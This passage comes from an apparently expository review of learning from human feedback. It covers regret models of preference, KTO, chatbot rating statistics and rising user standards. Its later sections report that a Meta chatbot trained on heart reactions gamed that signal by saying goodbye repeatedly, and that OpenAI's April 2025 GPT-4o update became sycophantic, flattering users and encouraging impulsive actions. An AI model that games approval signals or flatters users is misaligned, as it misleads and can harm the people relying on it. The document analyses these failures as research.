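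A second version reduces this problem by combining the trainers' reward models. Each model votes on every pair of behaviours, and the average vote becomes the label for training a new model, so an 80–20 vote counts as stronger evidence than a 55–45 vote. This version did best with both groups of trainers, and in the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks it outperformed an expert-designed reward. Pooling everyone's data in one model worked better in the bowling game but worse in the two harder tasks. Voting can cancel individual quirks, but if all trainers raise their standards in a similar way, their models will tend to make similar mistakes.

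The study doesn't settle whether a moving standard was the main problem. Ji and Chen found that a trainer often gave very different ratings to almost identical behaviour at different times, which fits a moving standard. Random or delayed ratings could produce the same pattern, though, and Ji and Chen didn't report whether later ratings were consistently stricter. Performance dropped when they removed the time windows and compared ratings from the whole session. This supports comparing ratings only within a window, but behaviours a few seconds apart also tend to happen in similar situations, which could make them easier to compare whether or not the trainer's standard moved.

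### Comparisons can have a reference point too

Pref-GUIDE's formula assumes that the preferred behaviour is the one with the higher total reward, or *partial return*. In 2022, a team of researchers questioned whether people make comparisons that way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge each stretch of behaviour by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions:

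regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

V* is the value of a state for an agent that behaves optimally from then on. Suppose two delivery vans are each five steps from their destination and every step gives a reward of −1. One van drives two steps towards it and the other two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each van half the time. The first van's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second van's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that about 98% of people will choose the first van.

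Regret is also the negative of the summed advantages, provided these are the advantages for an optimal agent. COACH instead uses the advantage over the agent's current policy. In the regret model, people always judge against optimal behaviour, so the best action scores 0 and every other action scores below 0, however much the agent has learned. Evidence for the regret model is therefore not evidence that trainers change their standard as the agent improves.

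The researchers tested both models with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who first learned the rules of a delivery game. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or preferred to hit a sheep, the researchers were left with 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

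The regret model had an average prediction error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the person's actual choice, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. This is an improvement, but much of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. When the difference in total reward was the same, people tended to prefer the drive that had improved the van's position more, which suggests that they consider where a drive leads as well as the reward it earns along the way.

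Knox and colleagues inferred rewards from the comparisons. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a nearly optimal driver more often than the partial-return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, and without them it did worse than random driving. The participants had learned the game's reward in advance, so the experiment shows how they judged drives against a known goal, not how people express their own values.

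### What comparisons can't reveal about risk

The 2022 paper also proves that regret-based comparisons can identify the best policy in some cases where comparisons of total reward cannot. In one example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action has equal chances of losing 10 and winning some other amount. The risky action is better on average if the win is 11, but the safe action is better if the win is 9.

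People who compare total rewards without error will prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell from their choices whether to gamble. Under the regret model, people judge the decision and ignore luck. They prefer both the win and the loss to the safe result if the win is 11, and the safe result to both if it is 9.

Random errors can help a learner recover the reward when people compare options by partial return, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. The learner can therefore estimate the size of the gap from how often people choose the better option. If they made no errors, their choices would show only which option is better.

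Comparisons of total reward also can't determine the absolute level. If each step in the delivery game earned 1 point instead of losing 1, people would make the same choices between drives of equal length, even though the best policy would be to avoid the destination.

### When a learner mistakes an advantage for a reward

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people compare partial return. If people compare regret instead, these algorithms learn an approximation of the optimal advantage and then use it as though it were a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

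If the learned advantage is exactly right, the mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the highest possible total is 0. For any discount factor, an agent can reach that total only by taking a best action every time. In the van example, a step towards the destination scores 0 and a step away scores −2. The agent may learn faster than it would from the true reward, because an action's immediate score already shows whether it is the best one. Standard Q-learning did learn faster this way in simulations on 100 grids.

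Comparisons of equal-length drives still don't determine the overall level of the learned scores. If the scores are all 1.5 points too high, driving back and forth becomes a circuit with a positive total score. If they are all 1 point too low, the agent will look for the quickest way to end the task, which could be hitting a sheep.

An agent that simply takes the action with the highest score, as TAMER's does, avoids both problems. In 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated preferences that followed the regret model, this agent and one that maximised its total score performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, two facts were enough to predict which would do better: whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total, and whether the best policy ended the task.

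Showing the learner what happens after the task ends can reduce the problem. Knox and colleagues included segments in which the agent had already finished and stayed where it was, earning 0 per step, which gave the learner a known zero to compare everything else with. In 30 grids, the highest score in each state moved significantly closer to 0 for every amount of training data. It did not reach 0 everywhere, and the researchers warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the task often remains.

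They also use the regret model to explain why companies can train a chat assistant as though each reply were a separate task. This common practice amounts to a discount factor of 0 between replies, which is hard to justify in a long conversation if the learned score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on later replies, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training code is the same under both interpretations, so the success of these models doesn't show which account of people's preferences is right.

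### Which mistakes change the ranking

Mistaking an optimal advantage for a reward is a fairly mild error because it preserves the order of the actions in each state. Ignoring a standard that moves with the agent can be worse. In the table at the start of this section, doing so made bad and alright behaviour look equally good, so an agent that took the highest-scoring action would have no reason to prefer alright behaviour.

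The simulations in the 2023 paper can't show how much damage this does, because their artificial raters always compared behaviour with the same optimum. Other simulations also leave out moving standards. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generates ratings by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal parts, numbered from 1 to 10. The clips come from agents at many stages of training, but clips with the same total reward get the same rating whether the agent was a beginner or an expert. An algorithm that does very well with such a rater could still fail with a person who expects more from the expert.

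A more realistic simulation would need to include the conditions under which a person gives each rating. Metz and colleagues propose describing these conditions as a *feedback state*, which covers the person's knowledge and tiredness, the information and controls on the screen, and the current state of the agent. In the equation for f, both m and c could depend on the feedback state, so a simulated trainer could become stricter as the agent improved or more lenient when tired.

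## 2024 to 2026: thumbs-up ratings of chat assistants

Someone who clicks the thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply is giving evaluative feedback, as the dog trainers did. But the trainers watched one agent closely and wanted it to learn, while many of a chat assistant's millions of users only want an answer, and some are trying to provoke it.

Users also can't see how their ratings affect the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. A rating might contribute to one of these updates, along with everyone else's, long after the user has forgotten giving it. Users therefore have little chance to adjust their feedback based on its effect, as one of Knox and Stone's trainers did after noticing that the robot hardly responded to the reward key.

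### How many replies get a rating

The highest published rates come from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) gives early results, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers August to November 2022. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counts ratings by 372 users of Google's coding assistant, Cider Chat. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate of heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 ratings of Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?*

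| Service | Replies with a rating | Positive and negative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, larger version, early results | 7.0% | 4.0% of replies up, 3.0% down |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | 4.5% | 2.3% of replies up, 2.2% down |
| Cider Chat, nine weeks | 0.6% | Not given |
| Meta AI | 0.1% (hearts only) | Positive only |
| Claude, October 2024 to November 2025 | Not given | 79.8% of ratings up, 20.2% down |

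Thumbs-up ratings outnumber thumbs-down wherever the table gives both, but users can be more negative in what they write. In Cider Chat, about 0.2% of users' messages were extremely negative and 0.03% were extremely positive. A learner that used only the thumbs ratings could miss many of these complaints.

It's hard to say how much of the praise is undeserved. The best check is on the smaller version of BlenderBot 3, where crowdworkers judged replies that users had rated. Users had liked about 52% of the replies they rated. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. If their sample was representative and they would have reversed every rating they disagreed with, they would have liked about 46%. That is a small surplus of praise, and users may have known better than the crowdworkers what they wanted.

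Claude's 80% thumbs-up share doesn't establish a positivity bias either, because users choose which replies to rate. If 90% of the replies were good and users always judged them correctly, an 80% share would mean that users were 2.25 times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one. If only half the replies were good, it would mean that users were four times as likely to rate a good reply as a bad one.

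Silence is also harder to interpret than it was with a single trainer. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, 34.6% of those who explained why they hadn't given feedback didn't know they could, and 26.9% had no time or interest. Silence for either reason doesn't indicate whether the reply was good. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm could infer what a trainer's silence meant from that trainer's other feedback, but most chatbot users give too little feedback for this.

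### KTO: learning from single labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train language models on comparisons between two replies, makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can use these ratings because it needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each reply to a prompt.

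KTO compares the model in training, π, with a fixed copy of its starting version, π_ref. The *implied reward* measures how much more likely the reply has become:

r(x,y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The value of a reply then depends on its label:

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the reply is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The setting β controls how sharply it rises, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable replies. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for each reply's label, so it makes desirable replies more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

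The reference point z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions of the model, which is the average implied reward of the replies that the current model would give. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The starting version gave each half the time, and the current model gives the first 80% of the time. The implied rewards are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so

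z₀ = 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) ≈ 0.19

With β and both weights set to 1, a "desirable" label on the first reply gives a value of σ(0.47 − 0.19), or about 0.57.

Calculating z₀ exactly would require the model to write many new replies, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of examples, pairs each prompt with the reply to the next prompt, and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. It uses this average as its estimate of z₀, or 0 if the average is negative. The original pairs would be a poor guide because people often select replies that are especially good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, since people give too much weight to what they have rated recently.

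That is an analogy, because the calculation doesn't measure what the rater expected. When training starts, the two versions of the model are identical, so z₀ is 0 whatever the raters expected. If users became stricter while the model stayed the same, z₀ wouldn't change. It therefore doesn't estimate m, the trainer's standard in the rating equation.

z₀ also cannot change the direction of an update, only its size. A thumbs-up always raises the reply's probability, even if it came from someone who praises everything. For a given label, the update is largest when r is near z₀ and shrinks to almost nothing when r is far from it. A label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned can therefore have almost no effect. This helps if the label is a mistake, but can also stop the model from learning something difficult.

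Prospect theory's loss aversion is also absent by default. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO's two weights are both 1 unless the labels are unbalanced, in which case Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D × number desirable) / (λ_U × number undesirable) ≤ 1.5

If there were ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, each desirable example would count 10 to 15 times as much as an undesirable one. The Claude sample has four thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, so each thumbs-down would count about 2.7 to 4 times as much as a thumbs-up. This weighting stops the more common label from dominating, but it doesn't identify which praise was undeserved.

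### Does KTO work with unbalanced labels?

Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs of replies into separate examples, labelling the preferred reply desirable and the other undesirable. They then discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, still did better when trained with KTO on the remaining data than a model trained with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. In a separate test on another model, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's replies beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO's, a difference within the margin of error.

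KTO can learn from few positive labels, but the researchers who tested this discarded desirable replies at random, so those that remained were still a fair sample. Users don't choose which replies to rate at random, and reweighting the ratings can't recover the opinions of people who never give one.

The reference point, z₀, also explains only part of KTO's advantage. On school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 49.5% without z₀ and 40.0% with DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the one people use to judge text.

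Later papers have adopted KTO without independently testing how it handles labels from self-selected raters. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts it to image generators and repeats the claim that it copes well with noisy labels. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to train models to be more factual and makes a similar claim about unbalanced labels.

### Learning from hearts

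Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model on Love Reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users could give a reply by holding a finger on it. The signal has no negative version. They chose it partly because it was correlated with people returning to the service. When the share of a new user's first-day replies that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

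The researchers built a reward model, P[Love], that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Replies with a heart counted as 1 and all others as 0, so a reply that someone hated got the same label as one that nobody rated.

Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111. A reply with a true chance of 0.2% would get a prediction of about 18%, but the ranking of replies stays the same. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted chance of a heart correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

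Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on P[Love]. All three also had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
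|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the test treated every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

The rise in "bye" came about because people often add a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to receive one. The heart may have been thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model treated it as a rating of the farewell. TAMER could assume that a trainer was responding to something the agent had done in the past second, but a heart can be a response to any earlier part of the conversation.

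The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In one case, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful than the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, which users seldom give a heart. These problems can arise even when users aren't too generous, because people give hearts to warm replies and to replies that end the conversation, and a model that maximises hearts will produce more of both.

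### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with thumbs ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

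OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. For this update, it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how it used fresher data and memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

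The new signal was one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI published no test of the update without it. The company's account suggests that users gave agreeable replies more approval than those replies deserved. OpenAI did not blame a surplus of positive ratings overall. Equal generosity to every reply would have given flattering replies no advantage over blunt ones.

The same preference could have hidden the problem before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. The company's measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, which can't reveal faults they share with the training signal.

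Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement and often regretted it. This suggests that ratings can help detect harms that users notice, but are less useful for detecting harms that users experience as help.

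This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Training on human judgements also doesn't necessarily reproduce the pattern. When they used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of such replies didn't change substantially.

### Do users' standards rise?

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The company may have changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. To separate these explanations, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. Voters can choose either reply, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers selected 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of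 models whose versions were fixed.

They assume that a voter rejects both replies when neither reaches a standard s:

"both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < s

Suppose voters compare two replies with qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a standard of 5 will choose the first, while one with a standard of 7 will reject both. The first reply is better in either case, so as standards rise, voters should reject both replies more often, but the weaker model should not win more often.

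The votes largely fit this prediction. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, though it had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

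A change in who votes doesn't explain the rise, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. Newcomers also became stricter. For each month later that they arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair on their first vote. The researchers relied on network addresses to identify voters, which is imperfect because people can share an address.

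Harder questions could produce the same rise. The researchers couldn't read the prompts, but adjusting for language, topic and difficulty labels only reduced the trend to 1.63 points a month. For easy prompts in English, the trend was 1.30 points a month. The researchers also can't tell whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely and noticed more faults in the same reply, since either would make the same model look worse over time.

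The result is good evidence of reference dependence, but the feedback wasn't policy-dependent, because the models being judged never changed. Chen and colleagues think voters' standards rose as chatbots in general improved. This is a plausible inference, but the study didn't measure which other chatbots people had used. By August 2024, the average model on the site had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet 20.6% of all votes were "both are bad", compared with 19.4% at the start.

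Voters were also no harsher right after seeing a strong model. This suggests that their standard changes slowly, unlike the standard of a trainer who compares each attempt with the last.

Thumbs ratings of Claude instead rose from 75.7% positive in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. This is compatible with the Arena result because Claude changed during that year. Software development also made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, and dissatisfied users may have stopped rating Claude or stopped using it. If users' standards did rise, the effect was too small to offset these other changes.

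A rising standard makes it risky to combine labels from different periods. A reply that users accepted in 2023 might be labeled "bad" in 2024, and KTO would treat the two labels as a disagreement about the reply. Chen and colleagues tested a correction that uses unchanged models for comparison. For each of 18 models, they measured how much rejections had risen in pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that rise from the model's own results. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

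This corrects a model's average, but it can't show which individual votes would have been different a year earlier. A method that trains on single labels would still need a way to handle each one.
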